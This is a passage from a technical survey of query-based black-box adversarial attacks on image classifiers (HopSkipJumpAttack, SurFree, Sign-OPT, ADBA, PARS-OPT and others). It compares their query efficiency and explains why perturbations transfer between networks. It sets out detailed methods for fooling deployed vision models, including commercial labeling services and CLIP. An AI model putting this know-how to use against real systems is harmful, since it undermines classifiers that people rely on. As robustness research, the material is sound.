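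An estimate with a cosine of only 0.02 is still useful, because that is eight times the typical cosine of a single random direction. If the boundary is flat, the distance to it from the original along any direction is inversely proportional to that direction's cosine with the normal, so the estimated direction reaches the boundary in one-eighth the distance. Poor estimates are good enough early on, when the current image is no better aligned than random noise. Later rounds need more probes, so the batch grows with $\sqrt{t}$.

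### Distances in 2019

Chen and his colleagues compared the two attacks at fixed query budgets, using 100 photographs from ImageNet and 1,000 images from CIFAR-10. The table gives median L2 distances on their ResNet networks. Changing every color value by one level produces a distance of about 1.5 on ImageNet and 0.22 on CIFAR-10.

| Test | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
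|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| | HopSkipJumpAttack | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, targeted | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| | HopSkipJumpAttack | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| | HopSkipJumpAttack | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | Boundary Attack | 7.83 | 5.91 | 0.59 |
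| | HopSkipJumpAttack | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |

After 1,000 queries, the untargeted attack on ImageNet typically changed a color value by about 6 levels, compared with 24 for the Boundary Attack. The targeted attack, in which the attacker chooses the wrong label, still made slightly larger changes than those 6 levels after 20,000 queries, so it needed more than twenty times as many queries to do as well. Chen and his colleagues attribute part of this gap to the starting image, since a random picture from the target class can lead to a bad local minimum. Even the untargeted attack had not converged on ImageNet after 25,000 queries.

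The absolute distances depend on the test. When Rahmati and colleagues ran HopSkipJumpAttack on 350 other photographs, they got medians of 14.56, 4.01 and 1.85 at the same three budgets, up to about twice the earlier medians. The Boundary Attack's distances were still about three to six times larger.

HopSkipJumpAttack also separates robust models from models that only hide their gradients. On MNIST, with perturbations limited to 0.3 in the L-infinity norm, it succeeded on 86% of images against a defensively distilled network after 1,000 queries and on 99% after 50,000. Against an adversarially trained network, it succeeded on 11.0% after 50,000 queries, and a multi-step white-box attack succeeded on 7.4%. It also worked on a random forest that first turned every pixel black or white, a model with no gradient. At the harder of two settings, it reached a median L2 distance of 3 within 3,000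 queries, while the Boundary Attack was still at 5 after 25,000.

### Flat boundaries as a shortcut

GeoDA, by Rahmati and colleagues, uses nearly the same signed average but relies more on the boundary being flat. The nearest point on a flat boundary lies along the normal from the original image. GeoDA therefore goes back to the original and searches along the estimated normal until the label changes, rather than stepping away from the current boundary point. It then estimates the normal again at the new crossing, because real boundaries curve a little.

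This procedure converges to the true minimum if the estimates are exact and the boundary's radius of curvature is larger than the minimum distance. With a limited number of queries, the best plan is to increase the number of probes by a constant factor each round, which was about 1.4 in the experiments. A rough estimate is enough early on, when the distance can still shrink a lot, but later the same error can cancel the improvement.

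GeoDA can also restrict the probes to smooth, low-frequency patterns, which reduces $d$. Cutting 150,528 dimensions to 5,625, for instance, should make an estimate within the smaller space about five times as accurate for the same number of probes. The price is that the attacker can no longer use sharp patterns, even if the nearest boundary point requires them. In the tests on ResNet-50, the restriction helped less and less as the budget grew:

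| Attack, median L2 distance | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 14.56 | 4.01 | 1.85 |
| GeoDA, all dimensions | 11.76 | 3.35 | 1.06 |
| GeoDA, low frequencies | 8.16 | 2.51 | 1.01 |

*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) applies the signed average to the compact code that an image generator turns into a picture, rather than to the pixels. Xu and colleagues describe another hybrid, SQBA, which combines HopSkipJumpAttack's estimate with a surrogate model's gradients.

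### Doing without the estimate

HopSkipJumpAttack's adversarial image doesn't improve while the attack is sending probes. *SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2020) plotted distance against queries and found long plateaus where the attacks were estimating normals. Earlier papers had plotted distance against rounds, which hid the plateaus. The paper's own attack, also called SurFree, uses no queries to estimate normals and tries many random directions instead.

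It uses geometry to get as much as it can from each direction. The original $o$, the current boundary point $x_b$ and a random direction define a plane. If the boundary is flat, it cuts this plane in a straight line through $x_b$. The segment from $o$ to the nearest point on that line meets the line at a right angle, so by Thales' theorem the nearest point lies on the circle whose diameter runs from $o$ to $x_b$. In the earlier example, with the original at (0, −3) and the current image at (4, 0), this circle passes through the nearest boundary point, (0, 0).

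Every point on the circle between $x_b$ and the nearest point is adversarial, and the points beyond the nearest one are not, so SurFree can bisect along the arc. It first tries angles of 30, 20 and 10 degrees on either side. If all six fail, it abandons the plane, slightly reduces the largest angle and draws a new direction perpendicular to the last 100. If one succeeds, it bisects to refine the angle $\theta$, and the distance is multiplied by $\cos\theta$. A 10-degree turn shortens the distance by 1.5%, and a 30-degree turn shortens it by 13%.

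Maho and colleagues tested SurFree on ResNet-18 with 350 photographs, starting every attack from the same adversarial image. Their comparison included QEBA, which estimates a direction as HopSkipJumpAttack does, but in a low-frequency space. The table gives the share of photographs for which each attack found an adversarial example within an L2 distance of 10, or about 6.6 levels per color value.

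| Attack | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 2,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 13% | 23% | 40% |
| GeoDA | 25% | 52% | 70% |
| QEBA | 32% | 46% | 69% |
| SurFree | 44% | 57% | 73% |

QEBA overtook the other attacks at around 3,750 queries, and by 10,000 its mean distance was 2.09, compared with 2.72 for SurFree, 3.48 for HopSkipJumpAttack and 4.63 for GeoDA. Estimating the normal therefore helps, but only when the attacker can make thousands of queries. GeoDA came last here but beat HopSkipJumpAttack at every number of queries tested in Rahmati's results. The two teams used different networks and settings, and one reported means and the other medians, so these results don't establish which of the two attacks is better.

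Some of SurFree's early lead comes from its choice of patterns. It builds its random directions from the small blocks used in JPEG compression and makes them stronger where the original image has more detail. At 1,000 queries, this reduced the mean distance from 17.20 with plain pixel noise to 10.22. With the full-image patterns that GeoDA and QEBA use, SurFree still led, but only up to about 800 queries. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) still selected it as a strong L2 attack for small query budgets.

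### Mixing the old direction with the normal

The estimated normal would be the best search direction if the boundary were flat and the estimate exact. In practice the boundary curves and the estimate has errors, so switching entirely to the normal can undo earlier progress. *TtBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines the normal with the current direction, using a weight $k$ to control how far the search turns toward the normal.

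As $k$ rises from zero, the distance to the boundary first falls and then rises. The attack uses bisection to find $k_{\text{bridge}}$, the value at which the distance returns to its starting value, and then sets $k$ to two-thirds of $k_{\text{bridge}}$. Wang's team found empirically that this was close to the best choice. A symmetric dip would have its lowest point at one-half, so a minimum near two-thirds means that the distance typically rises faster after the minimum than it fell before it. TtBA also detects when the direction is stuck in a local optimum and moves it out. The team tested it on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and it outperformed earlier targeted and untargeted attacks on most combinations of dataset and network.

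### Curved boundaries and noisy answers

All these methods assume that the boundary is nearly flat close to the current image. *CGBA* (2023) describes how a search along the estimated normal gains less as the boundary curves more, and can miss the adversarial region altogether if that region is narrow. CGBA therefore follows a semicircle, as SurFree does, but in the plane that contains the estimated normal instead of a random direction.

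Narrow regions are mainly a problem for targeted attacks, because one chosen label covers much less space than all the wrong labels combined. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) uses the edges in the target-class image, instead of boundary geometry, to decide where to change that image in the early stage. It reports that its attack needs nearly 70% fewer queries than earlier attacks when the query budget is small.

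A flat decision boundary doesn't guarantee success, though. *DeltaBound Attack* (Rossi, 2022) compared HopSkipJumpAttack with a simpler random search over directions on medical data with 30 features. With 500 queries per case, the random search did better on all the models, including decision trees, whose boundaries have corners, and logistic regression, whose boundary is flat.

Bisection assumes that the line from the original to the adversarial image crosses the boundary only once. If the line crosses several times, bisection can settle on a distant crossing, which makes the model look more robust than it is. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) suggests that this may have happened when HopSkipJumpAttack was used on models that flag attacks on power systems. For some data points that random noise could flip, the attack reported a distant boundary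 even after about 10,900 queries each. The paper recommends restarting the attack several times and comparing the result with random noise.

Noisy answers do more damage to bisection than to the signed average. If a model gives a random wrong answer 10% of the time, the useful part of the average shrinks by a fifth, and about 1.6 times as many probes make up for it. Bisection cannot recover from a wrong answer, because each answer permanently discards half of the remaining interval. If the first answer is wrong, the search discards the half that contains the boundary and ends up near the midpoint, however many queries follow. With 26 queries and an error rate of 1%, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 23%.

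Chen and his colleagues encountered this with a defense that classifies many randomly shifted copies of an image and takes a majority vote. They stopped the bisection earlier, at 1% of the interval, and with 2,000 queries the attack still succeeded on 82% of MNIST images within an L-infinity budget of 0.3. *PopSkipJump* (2021) gives a more general solution, which treats each answer as uncertain evidence of where the boundary lies, estimates the noise level, and sends enough extra probes to compensate. On a model without noise, it is equivalent to HopSkipJumpAttack.

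## Ray-search attacks: looking for the direction in which the boundary is nearest

A ray-search attack searches over directions from the original image, whereas HopSkipJumpAttack moves from one point on the decision boundary to another. Each direction defines a ray, a straight line running outward from the original, and the attack looks for the ray that reaches the boundary in the shortest distance.

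### A distance in place of a label

Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, turned this search into an ordinary minimization problem. For an original image $x_0$ with label $y_0$, they defined

$$g(\theta) = \min\left\{\lambda > 0 : c\left(x_0 + \lambda \tfrac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\right) \neq y_0\right\},$$

the distance from the original to the boundary along direction $\theta$. For a targeted attack, the condition is that the model returns the chosen label.

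$g$ usually changes gradually as the ray turns, whereas the label changes abruptly. Suppose again that the boundary is the horizontal axis of a plane and the original is at (0, −3). $g$ is 5 along the ray toward (4, 0) and 4.92 along the ray toward (3.9, 0). Because small turns like this change $g$ slightly, it has a slope that an attacker can follow downhill. $g$ can still jump where a ray just misses a bulge in the boundary and continues to whatever part of the boundary lies behind it.

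Computing each value of $g$ takes several queries. On a new ray, the attack steps outward until the label changes, then bisects the last step. When the direction changes only slightly, the boundary should be at about the same distance as before, so the attack starts at that distance and moves 1% at a time until it has a point on each side of the boundary, then bisects between them.

### From a dozen queries per probe to one

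Opt-attack, the method in the 2018 paper, turns the direction slightly by a random vector $u$, measures $g$ again, and estimates the slope as

$$\frac{g(\theta + \beta u) - g(\theta)}{\beta}\, u, \qquad \beta = 0.005 .$$

It averages 20 such estimates and moves $\theta$ in the direction opposite their average. It also works on models without gradients. On MNIST digits, it fooled a boosted decision-tree model with a mean L2 distance of 0.61 after about 5,100 queries, and a neural network with a mean distance of 1.19 after about 22,900.

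Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*, replaced each measurement with a single query. The attacker only needs to know whether the turn brought the boundary closer, and can find out by testing the new direction at the old distance. In the example above, the old distance is 5. One turned ray passes through (3, 1) at that distance, which is above the axis and gets a wrong label, so the boundary on this ray is closer than 5. Another passes through (4.8, −1.6), which keeps the original label, so the boundary there is farther away. Sign-OPT combines $Q$ such answers:

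$$\hat g = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q} \mathrm{sign}\big(g(\theta + \epsilon u_q) - g(\theta)\big)\, u_q .$$

Suppose that each probe in Opt-attack takes 2 queries to bracket the boundary and 10 to bisect. Twenty probes then take 240 queries, whereas Sign-OPT needs only one query per probe. A sign contains less information than a slope, but the loss is modest. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors* that for $q$ perpendicular probes in $d$ dimensions, the squared cosine between the sign-based estimate and the true gradient averages $\frac{1}{d}\left(\frac{2}{\pi}(q-1) + 1\right)$, in line with the rough formula for HopSkipJumpAttack's estimate. Exact slopes would give $q/d$. About 31 signs therefore give as accurate an estimate as 20 exact slopes, so Sign-OPT needs about 31 queries where Opt-attack needs 240.

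Cheng and colleagues settled on 200 probes per estimate. They used 100 ImageNet photographs to compare untargeted attacks on ResNet-50. The table gives average L2 distances.

| Attack | 4,000 queries | 30,000 queries | 160,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 209.63 | 17.40 | 4.62 |
| Opt-attack | 83.85 | 16.77 | 4.27 |
| Guessing Smart, without its surrogate | 16.69 | 13.27 | 12.88 |
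| Sign-OPT | 23.19 | 2.99 | 1.21 |

Sign-OPT got closer to the original image with 30,000 queries than Opt-attack did with 160,000. Guessing Smart, Brunner's improved random walk, was ahead at 4,000 queries but barely improved after that. HopSkipJumpAttack, which also averages signed probes, performed about as well as Sign-OPT on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It improved slightly faster at first, but Sign-OPT sometimes ended closer.

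The paper also proves a bound on the remaining slope of $g$, but one term scales as $d/\sqrt{Q}$ and doesn't shrink however long the attack runs. With 200 probes on a photograph, $d/\sqrt{Q}$ is over 10,000, so the evidence for Sign-OPT comes from the experiments.

### Comparing directions without measuring them

Under an L-infinity budget, the attacker can limit the search to directions in which every color value moves by the same amount, up or down. RayS, an attack from 2020, starts by moving all of them up. It then reverses one block of values at a time, keeps a reversal if $g$ falls, and moves on to smaller blocks. In effect, it searches for the pattern of signs that FGSM takes directly from the gradient. RayS measures $g$ by bisection, which takes about 10 queries each time.

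*ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of these queries by comparing two candidate directions at the same trial distance. If only one direction gives a wrong label at that distance, the boundary is closer in that direction, so the attack keeps it without locating either boundary exactly.

Suppose the best distance so far is 0.40, on a scale where colors run from 0 to 1, and two candidate directions meet the boundary at 0.34 and 0.22, which the attack doesn't know. At 0.40 the model mislabels the image in both directions, so the attack halves the distance. At 0.20 the model labels both correctly, so the attack tries 0.30, where the model mislabels only the candidate with its boundary at 0.22. The attack has used six queries and records 0.30 as the new best distance. If the model had labeled both candidates correctly at 0.40, the attack would have dropped them after two queries.

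A better trial distance is the median of the distances at which boundaries tend to lie, because each candidate then has an even chance of succeeding. If the two outcomes are independent, exactly one candidate succeeds half the time, so a comparison takes two attempts on average, or four queries. In practice, ADBA-md, the version that uses the median, needed between 3.4 and 3.9 queries per comparison, including those that ended after two queries.

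Wang and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on six ImageNet networks, using 1,000 images for each, a perturbation limit of 0.05 (about 13 levels) and at most 10,000 queries. ADBA-md succeeded on at least 99.3% of images on every network. On ResNet-50, its successful attacks took a median of 273 queries, compared with 721 for RayS, which succeeded nearly as often. Sign-OPT succeeded on 22.5% of images and HopSkipJumpAttack on 12.7%. ADBA-md's advantage over RayS is therefore speed, while its much larger lead over the other two attacks shows that searching over signs works well for this norm.

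### A step that looks ahead

Sign-OPT forgets its earlier gradient estimates as soon as it has used them. ARS-OPT, by Xu and colleagues, accumulates them in a second direction $m$, called the momentum. Each round has three steps:

1. Blend the current direction with the momentum to get a lookahead direction, $\tilde\theta_t = (1-\alpha_t)\theta_t + \alpha_t m_t$.
2. Estimate the gradient of $g$ at $\tilde\theta_t$, using one-query signs for the direction and bisection for the size of the slope.
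3. Step downhill from $\tilde\theta_t$ to get the next direction, and update $m$ with a scaled-up copy of the estimate.

The scaling matters because a few random probes capture very little of the gradient. With 200 probes on a 224-by-224 photograph, the average estimate is the true gradient shrunk by a factor of about 1,200. Scaling each estimate up by that factor makes it correct on average, so random errors partly cancel as the momentum accumulates.

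For an idealized version of the method, Xu's team proved that the gap to the best possible distance shrinks as $1/T^2$ over $T$ rounds, compared with $(\ln T)/T$ for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that $g$ is smooth and convex. The convexity assumption can't strictly hold, because $g$ doesn't depend on the length of $\theta$, and any convex function with that property is constant.

In the experiments, ARS-OPT's advantage over Sign-OPT depended on the task. In targeted attacks on the Swin Transformer, an image classifier, ARS-OPT reached a mean L2 distance of 6.96 after 20,000 queries, compared with 19.95 for Sign-OPT. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, ARS-OPT did slightly worse than Sign-OPT from 4,000 queries onward.

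### Adding a surrogate's gradient

PARS-OPT adds gradients from surrogate models, which are informative because different networks share some adversarial directions. It takes this method from Ma and colleagues' Prior-OPT attack. The attacker first finds the surrogate's boundary along the current ray, which requires no queries to the target. At that point, the original label's score equals the highest score among the other labels. Turning the ray to increase the difference between the original label's score and that highest other score pushes the boundary outward, so the gradient of this difference points the same way as the gradient of the surrogate's $g$.

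Choosing how much weight to give the surrogate's gradient is harder. Earlier hybrids, including Brunner's, set the weight by trial and error. Prior-Sign-OPT, a simpler method in the same paper, weights the gradient by +1 or −1, as it does each random probe. Prior-OPT uses bisection to measure how steeply the target's $g$ changes along the surrogate's gradient, and sets the weight accordingly.

Suppose the surrogate's gradient has a cosine of 0.3 with the true one, and the attacker uses 200 random probes on a 224-by-224 photograph. The probes alone give an estimate with a cosine of about 0.03. Adding the surrogate's gradient with the same weight as each probe raises the cosine to 0.05, while weighting it by its measured slope raises the cosine to 0.30. If the surrogate's gradient is useless, its measured slope is close to zero and the estimate's cosine falls back to about 0.03, with a few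 bisections wasted on measuring the slope.

Xu and colleagues compared their attacks with 13 earlier ones on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table shows the mean L2 distances for some of these attacks against Inception-v4. This model takes larger photographs, so changing every color value by one level gives a distance of about 2 rather than 1.5. The surrogates, Inception-ResNet-v2 and Xception, are also convolutional networks. "Smaller space" means the attack draws its probes from a space with fewer dimensions than the image.

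| Attack | Aid | Untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 queries | Targeted, 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | none | 44.53 | 11.65 | 19.52 |
| Sign-OPT | none | 48.23 | 8.79 | 16.28 |
| ARS-OPT | none | 46.60 | 9.30 | 12.69 |
| CGBA-H | smaller space | 15.12 | 4.10 | 11.56 |
| QEBA | smaller space | 16.54 | 3.66 | 9.25 |
| AHA | smaller space | 42.06 | 8.52 | 8.12 |
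| ARS-OPT-S | smaller space | 25.02 | 3.92 | 7.38 |
| Prior-OPT | two surrogates | 13.42 | 3.12 | 17.98 |
| PARS-OPT | two surrogates | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.32 |

CGBA-H is the variant of CGBA for targeted attacks, and AHA uses the results of past queries to choose new ones. Xu's methods came first in all three columns. PARS-OPT did best in the untargeted tests, and ARS-OPT-S did best in the targeted test without using a surrogate. In the untargeted tests, PARS-OPT was only 2% ahead of Prior-OPT at 10,000 queries, so most of its advantage there came from the surrogates. The team reports that its methods also beat the 13 attacks on CIFAR-10.

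They tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text, against only Sign-OPT and Prior-OPT. An untargeted attack counted as successful if it changed color values by less than about 8 levels on average. The table gives success rates for the version with a ViT-L/14 image network.

| Attack on CLIP | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 15.2% | 19.4% |
| ARS-OPT | 16.2% | 30.7% |
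| Prior-OPT, ResNet-50 as surrogate | 34.9% | 51.4% |
| PARS-OPT, ResNet-50 as surrogate | 36.2% | 65.8% |
| Prior-OPT, ResNet-50 and ConViT | 50.1% | 73.4% |
| PARS-OPT, ResNet-50 and ConViT | 48.7% | 78.8% |

Surrogates gave the attacks a large early lead, and the lookahead step added to it later.

### When the surrogate is a poor guide

The target, a Swin Transformer, has a very different design from ResNet-50, a convolutional network. With ResNet-50 as its only surrogate, Prior-OPT reached an untargeted distance of 9.62 after 10,000 queries, barely better than Sign-OPT's 9.90 without a surrogate. Adding ConViT, also a transformer, cut the distance to 4.90. PARS-OPT gained more from ResNet-50, reaching 5.01 compared with 7.21 for ARS-OPT, which uses no surrogate. But when both methods searched the smaller space, adding ResNet-50 made the result slightly worse, at 4.31 compared with 3.99.

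In targeted attacks, a surrogate can help at first and hinder later. Against Inception-v4, PARS-OPT with one surrogate was well ahead of ARS-OPT after 2,000 queries (49.37 compared with 65.53), but behind it by 20,000 (13.67 compared with 12.69). Prior-OPT with one surrogate also finished behind Sign-OPT. Part of the difficulty is that a ray that reaches the chosen class in the target may reach a different class in the surrogate. Ma's team explains that the attacker must then pick a substitute class before computing the surrogate's gradient.

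The cosine formula describes only a single estimate, so it doesn't predict that a surrogate could do this much harm. A series of well-aimed steps can still end in a poor local minimum, and Xu's team credits the lookahead step with reducing that risk.

Defenses also make choosing a surrogate harder. Xu's team used an adversarially trained surrogate to attack adversarially trained networks, so to repeat those results, an attacker must guess that the target has this defense.

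### Starting from a better direction

A good starting direction can save more queries than a better search. DPAttack, from *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, builds one without querying the target. It splits the original image into small blocks, measures how strongly each spatial frequency varies from block to block, and generates noise with the same mix of frequencies. The sign of the noise then determines whether each color value moves up or down. Networks tend to be most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in ordinary images. On ResNet-50, the boundary was on average 20 levels away in this direction, compared with 132 in RayS's starting direction.

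The search then resembles ADBA's, except that it keeps neighboring values with the same sign together. With blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, this reduces about 150,000 values to about 11,000 groups. The table shows success rates for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, with 200 images and an L-infinity budget of 0.05. DPAttack's figures include the roughly 15 queries it uses to choose a block size.

| Attack | 50 queries | 200 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
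|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 6.0% | 17.5% | 20.5% | 21.0% |
| RayS | 16.5% | 51.0% | 89.5% | 100% |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 71.0% | 93.5% | 100% |
| DPAttack | 55.0% | 75.0% | 97.5% | 100% |

DPAttack's advantage over ADBA is largest when the attacker can make the fewest queries. Against four commercial image-labeling services, DPAttack succeeded on 75% to 100% of images with about 20 queries on average, while ADBA succeeded on 33% to 83%. Against an adversarially trained ImageNet network, the gap was much smaller. After 1,000 queries, DPAttack's success rate was 48.5% and ADBA's was 45.0%.

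TEA, the edge-based targeted attack from *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, produces a better starting point for other attacks, though it isn't a ray search itself. It blends a photograph of the chosen class toward the original image, mainly in smooth areas, and leaves the photograph's edges almost unchanged because networks rely on edges to recognize objects. It does this first over the whole image, then patch by patch. On average, TEA needed 251 queries to cut the distance to the original by 60%, compared with 845 for AHA, the next fastest attack.

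After about 600 queries on ResNet-50, TEA's median L2 distance was 45.6, compared with 61.2 for AHA. A distance of 45.6 is still a typical change of about 30 levels per color value, which is plainly visible. CGBA-H then continues from TEA's result. By 20,000 queries, the distance was 4.01 for the combination and 4.19 for CGBA-H alone. On a vision transformer, CGBA-H alone ended with the smaller distance. TEA's early advantage is therefore useful mainly to an attacker who has to stop early.

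*GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem specific to targeted attacks that search over signs. The attacker can build a ray from a photograph of the chosen class by recording whether each of its color values is higher or lower than in the original. This discards the size of the differences, so the ray may miss the class. On ImageNet, only 10% of such rays reached the chosen class, compared with 0.5% of rays built from photographs of other classes.

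GuidedRay creates many variants of the photograph by rotating it, cropping it, shifting its colors or adding noise. It tests each resulting ray with one query at a single distance. This can reject a ray that would have worked at another distance, but it takes far fewer queries than searching along every ray. When a test succeeds, GuidedRay bisects to find the boundary and continues with the block reversals of RayS.

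With one reference photograph and 5,000 queries, GuidedRay succeeded on 81.0% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 69.5% for Bounce, the best of five earlier attacks. On ImageNet it succeeded on 40.2%, compared with 35.5% for HopSkipJumpAttack. The ImageNet test let each pixel value change by up to 0.2, or 51 levels, four times the limit in the ADBA and DPAttack tests. With 30 reference photographs, GuidedRay's ImageNet success rate rose to 77.4%, but the earlier attacks had only one photograph each.

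### Which results are comparable

The ImageNet tests differ in aim, norm, target and number of queries:

| Study | Aim | Measure | Targets | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, Sign-OPT | untargeted | L2 distance | ResNet-50 | 4,000–160,000 |
| Wang and colleagues, ADBA | untargeted | success within L-infinity 0.05 | ResNet-50 and five others | up to 10,000 |
| Xu and colleagues, PARS-OPT | both | mean L2 distance | Inception-v4, Swin Transformer | 2,000–20,000 |
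| *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, DPAttack | untargeted | success within L-infinity 0.05 | ResNet-50 and others | 5–5,000 |
| *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, TEA | targeted | median L2 distance | ResNet-50 and three others | 100–20,000 |
| Yuan and colleagues, GuidedRay | targeted | success within L-infinity 0.2 | DenseNet-121 | 500–5,000 |

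The ADBA and DPAttack tests are the most similar, with the same aim, norm, budget and network design, but their results differ. The simpler version of ADBA took a median of 339 queries on ResNet-50 in its own paper and 102 in the DPAttack paper. HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on 12.7% of images within 10,000 queries in one paper and on 21.0% within 5,000 in the other. Differences in the images, trained weights or settings evidently affect the results as much as some of the improvements these papers report.

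The TEA tests have a more serious discrepancy. HopSkipJumpAttack's median targeted distance on ResNet-50 was 79.6 after 20,000 queries, while Chen's team had reached 10.95 with the same number of queries. HopSkipJumpAttack probably ran under poor settings in the TEA tests, so the comparisons with AHA and CGBA-H are better evidence of TEA's advantage.

None of these studies tests PARS-OPT, DPAttack, TEA and GuidedRay against one another. Yuan's team left out attacks that use surrogate models because GuidedRay doesn't need one.

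## Why a perturbation made for one model fools another

PARS-OPT and similar attacks use a surrogate to save queries, but they still check their progress against the target. A plain transfer attack has no such check, so it works only if the surrogate and the target get the same altered images wrong.

### Two halves of a training set

Szegedy and colleagues first observed that a perturbation made for one neural network often fools another. They split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves and trained small networks on each. For one network, they searched for the smallest change to each test digit that caused an error, then gave the altered digits to the other networks. A network of the same design, trained on the other half, misclassified 5.9% of the altered digits. Random noise of the same size caused errors on 2.4%, so the attack barely transferred.

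They then scaled up each perturbation from a typical 0.06 per pixel to 0.1, keeping its direction. The network trained on the other half now misclassified 43% of the digits, and a network of a different size trained on the same half misclassified 98%. Random noise of the same size still caused an error rate below 3%.

The smallest change that fools a network moves the input just past that network's decision boundary. If a second network's boundary is slightly farther out, the same change doesn't reach it. Transfer attacks therefore usually push the input as far into the wrong class's region as the perturbation budget allows.

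Goodfellow and colleagues also used their weighted-sum argument for FGSM to explain transfer. They argued that models trained for the same task learn similar weights, so similar perturbations fool them. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) illustrates this with two logistic regressions, which really are weighted sums. The two models learned similar weights from different subsets of MNIST 3s and 7s, so they have similar adversarial examples.

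### A step along the surrogate's gradient

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how much an attacker loses by using the wrong model's gradient. Let $g$ be the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the image, and $\hat g$ the surrogate's. A small change $\delta$ raises the target's loss by about $g \cdot \delta$. An attacker with an L2 budget of $\epsilon$ who has only the surrogate moves the full distance along $\hat g$, so $\delta = \epsilon\, \hat g / \|\hat g\|_2$ and

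$$\Delta \ell \approx \epsilon\, \frac{\hat g \cdot g}{\|\hat g\|_2} = \epsilon\, \|g\|_2 \cos\theta \;\le\; \epsilon\, \|g\|_2 ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. The right-hand side is what a white-box attacker gets from the target's own gradient.

Suppose the image has two numbers, the target's gradient is (3, 1) and the surrogate's is (1, 2). The attack takes a step of length 0.1 along the surrogate's gradient. The dot product of the gradients is 5 and the surrogate's gradient has length $\sqrt5$, so the target's loss rises by $0.1 \times 5/\sqrt5 \approx 0.22$. A white-box step of the same length, along the target's own gradient, raises it by $0.1 \times \sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$. The ratio is 0.71, the cosine of the 45-degree angle between the gradients.

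An L-infinity step uses only the signs of the surrogate's gradient. Here both gradients are positive in both entries, so the surrogate and the target give the same step, (0.1, 0.1), and the transfer attack does as well as the white-box one. If the signs disagreed in an entry, the step in that entry would lower the target's loss. Rounding the target's weights, or anything else that changes the direction of its gradient, can weaken the attack by making signs disagree.

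Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, compared five large ImageNet networks and found that untargeted adversarial examples made on one network fooled another on 61% to 95% of 100 photographs. The cosines between the networks' gradients were close to zero, and under the formula this seems at first to mean that the examples should not transfer. They took the low cosines as evidence against Goodfellow's explanation.

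The size of the perturbations probably explains why attacks transfer between models whose gradients are nearly perpendicular. Liu's team changed color values by about 23 levels out of 255, while the Boundary Attack's smallest perturbations on ResNet-50 were typically 0.08 of a level. If the boundary is flat, the distance to it along a given direction is inversely proportional to the cosine of the angle between that direction and the model's gradient. A direction with a cosine of only 0.02 would then reach the boundary at 4 levels, well within the 23 that Liu's team used. A typical random direction in 150,528 dimensions would need about 31 levels, even if it pointed toward the boundary. In Liu's tests, random noise did transfer much worse than the attacks. Real boundaries curve, so this is only a rough check.

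### Close boundaries and shared directions

The gradient is the steepest direction, but many other directions also lead to a wrong label. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted how many mutually perpendicular ones there are in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. For any set of mutually perpendicular directions, the squared cosines of their angles with the gradient add up to at most 1. If a direction needs a cosine of at least $\alpha$ to change the label within the perturbation budget, at most $1/\alpha^2$ perpendicular directions can do so. When the budget is five times the step needed along the gradient, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and the limit is 25 directions.

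On MNIST, with perturbations of L2 length 5, they found an average of 44 perpendicular directions that fooled a fully connected surrogate. About 25 of these also fooled a deeper target. Random perturbations of the same length, drawn from the space that the directions span, fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89%. Two convolutional networks shared far fewer directions. Of the 15 that fooled the surrogate, only about 2 also fooled the target, though random perturbations from the space spanned by all 15 still fooled the target 63% of the time.

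They also measured how far apart the models' decision boundaries are. Starting from a test digit and moving in an adversarial direction, they reached the first network's boundary at an average distance of 1.64 and another network's boundary within a further 0.32. When the second network had adversarial training, the gap was 0.63, still small compared with the perturbation budget of 5. These distances fit the earlier result from Szegedy's team, who had stretched their perturbations from an L2 length of about 1.7 to 2.8. Support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, were an exception, because directions that fooled them reached the other models' boundaries much farther away.

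Some useful directions are better than others. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026), the distance to the boundary grew with each dimension added to a subspace, and most of the growth came in the first few dimensions.

### Features that people do not see

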